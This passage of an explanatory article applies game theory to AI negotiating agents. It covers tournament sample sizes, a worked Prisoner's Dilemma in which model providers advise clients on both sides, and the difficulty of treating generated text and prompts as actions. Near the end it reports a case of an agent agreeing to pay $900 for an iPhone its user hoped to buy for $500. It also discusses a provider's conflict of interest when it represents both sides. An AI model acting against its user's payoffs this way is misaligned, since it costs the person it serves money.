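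These games involve no conversation, so the rankings may not carry over to negotiation. The researchers could reliably detect more of the differences between models as they added repetitions, up to about 150. By that standard, Albayaydh and Zhao's 30 trials are enough to distinguish 100% from 3.3%, but not to rank two models with similar records.

### One adviser for many people

So far, each side has chosen its own model. If many people use the same model, it may end up on both sides of a negotiation. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the strategic players are then the models, or the companies that provide them, and not their users. In its theoretical analysis, each provider tells its clients what to do to maximize their total utility, and the clients obey. Clients are matched at random, and nobody knows which provider is advising the other side.

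Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −2, −2 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

Provider 1 advises 90% of the clients in each role and provider 2 advises the other 10%. Suppose provider 2 tells its clients to defect. Provider 1 has these options:

- If all its clients cooperate, they average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3.
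- If all its clients defect, they always get −4.
- If its row clients cooperate and its column clients defect, they average −2.5 when they meet each other and −4.5 against provider 2's clients, which comes to −2.7 overall.

Cooperation is therefore provider 1's best response. Provider 2's best response is to tell its clients to defect, which gives them an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

For a single client of provider 1, however, defecting is the best response. It would raise that client's expected payoff from −2.3 to −0.4, because one person's choice has no effect on what the other clients do. A change in provider 1's instructions, by contrast, affects both sides of most of its clients' games. The best response therefore depends on whether the player is the client or the provider, even though the payoff matrix is the same.

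Provider 1's clients do better in this equilibrium than if everyone defected, but worse than provider 2's clients, so they have a reason to switch. With these payoffs, the equilibrium holds only while provider 1 has at least 60% of the clients. Shaki and colleagues treat the shares as fixed, but acknowledge that users may change providers in practice.

A large share can also be an advantage. In another of their examples, three players each choose an action, those in the majority split a prize, and the larger provider's clients do better. If each provider advises only one role, size does not affect the possible equilibrium outcomes. For instance, if one company's model advised only oven buyers and another's only oven sellers, the game would have the same equilibria as if the users chose for themselves.

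A provider that represents both sides of the oven negotiation would have a conflict of interest, because the offer with the highest total utility is €10,000 with quick delivery, but the bakery would prefer to pay €9,000. The provider would also need a common scale for the two utilities.

Shaki and colleagues present their analysis as a possible future. Companies now typically optimize their models to be useful to individual users. If every copy of a model maximized only its own user's payoff, all the copies would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the researchers prove that providers who interact repeatedly can approximately sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each provider more than the minimum the others could force on it. Two competing providers could therefore keep their clients cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they value future payoffs highly enough.

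### Text, prompts and users' payoffs

A normal-form game starts with a list of actions, but nobody can list everything a language model might write. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^200 possible sequences of 50 words. The set is finite, so Nash's theorem still applies, but no computer could search all of it for a best response.

Researchers also need to know which messages count as offers. "Would you consider €9,000?" might be a binding proposal or just a question. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this problem by having models submit offers and acceptances as commands, separate from ordinary messages. The messages can still influence what the other model accepts. Albayaydh and Zhao let models negotiate in unstructured conversation and had to correct their results because their software had misread some outcomes. After the correction, the agreement rates were about 97% and 93%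 for the two models, compared with 100% for both under a structured protocol.

It is also unclear whether the action is a model alone or a model together with its instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts people wrote and refined for a competition. It concludes that principles from human negotiation theory remain crucial, which suggests that instructions matter. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, participants' negotiating instructions made little difference. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which employees' agents traded books, likewise found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

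These results are compatible if carefully developed prompts have more effect than a request to be friendly or aggressive. To test this, researchers would have to treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate action. Five models with ten prompts each make 50 actions and 2,500 pairings of buyer and seller, which would require 1.5 million negotiations over Bergemann and colleagues' 600 items. Their tournament used the same prompt template for all five models. The template included advice to open aggressively, so o3's success might depend partly on how well it applies that advice.

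Finally, the model may not know its user's payoffs. If it infers the user's preferences incorrectly, its best response for those preferences can still be a poor choice for the user. In Project Swap, each participant had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes and separately ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their users.

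Even when the model has the right information, it may not act on it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Judged by the buyer's payoffs, the agent should have walked away. The best-response test is meaningful only with the user's payoffs, because almost any behaviour is a best response for some utility function. Agreeing to $900 could be one if the model put a high value on closing deals.
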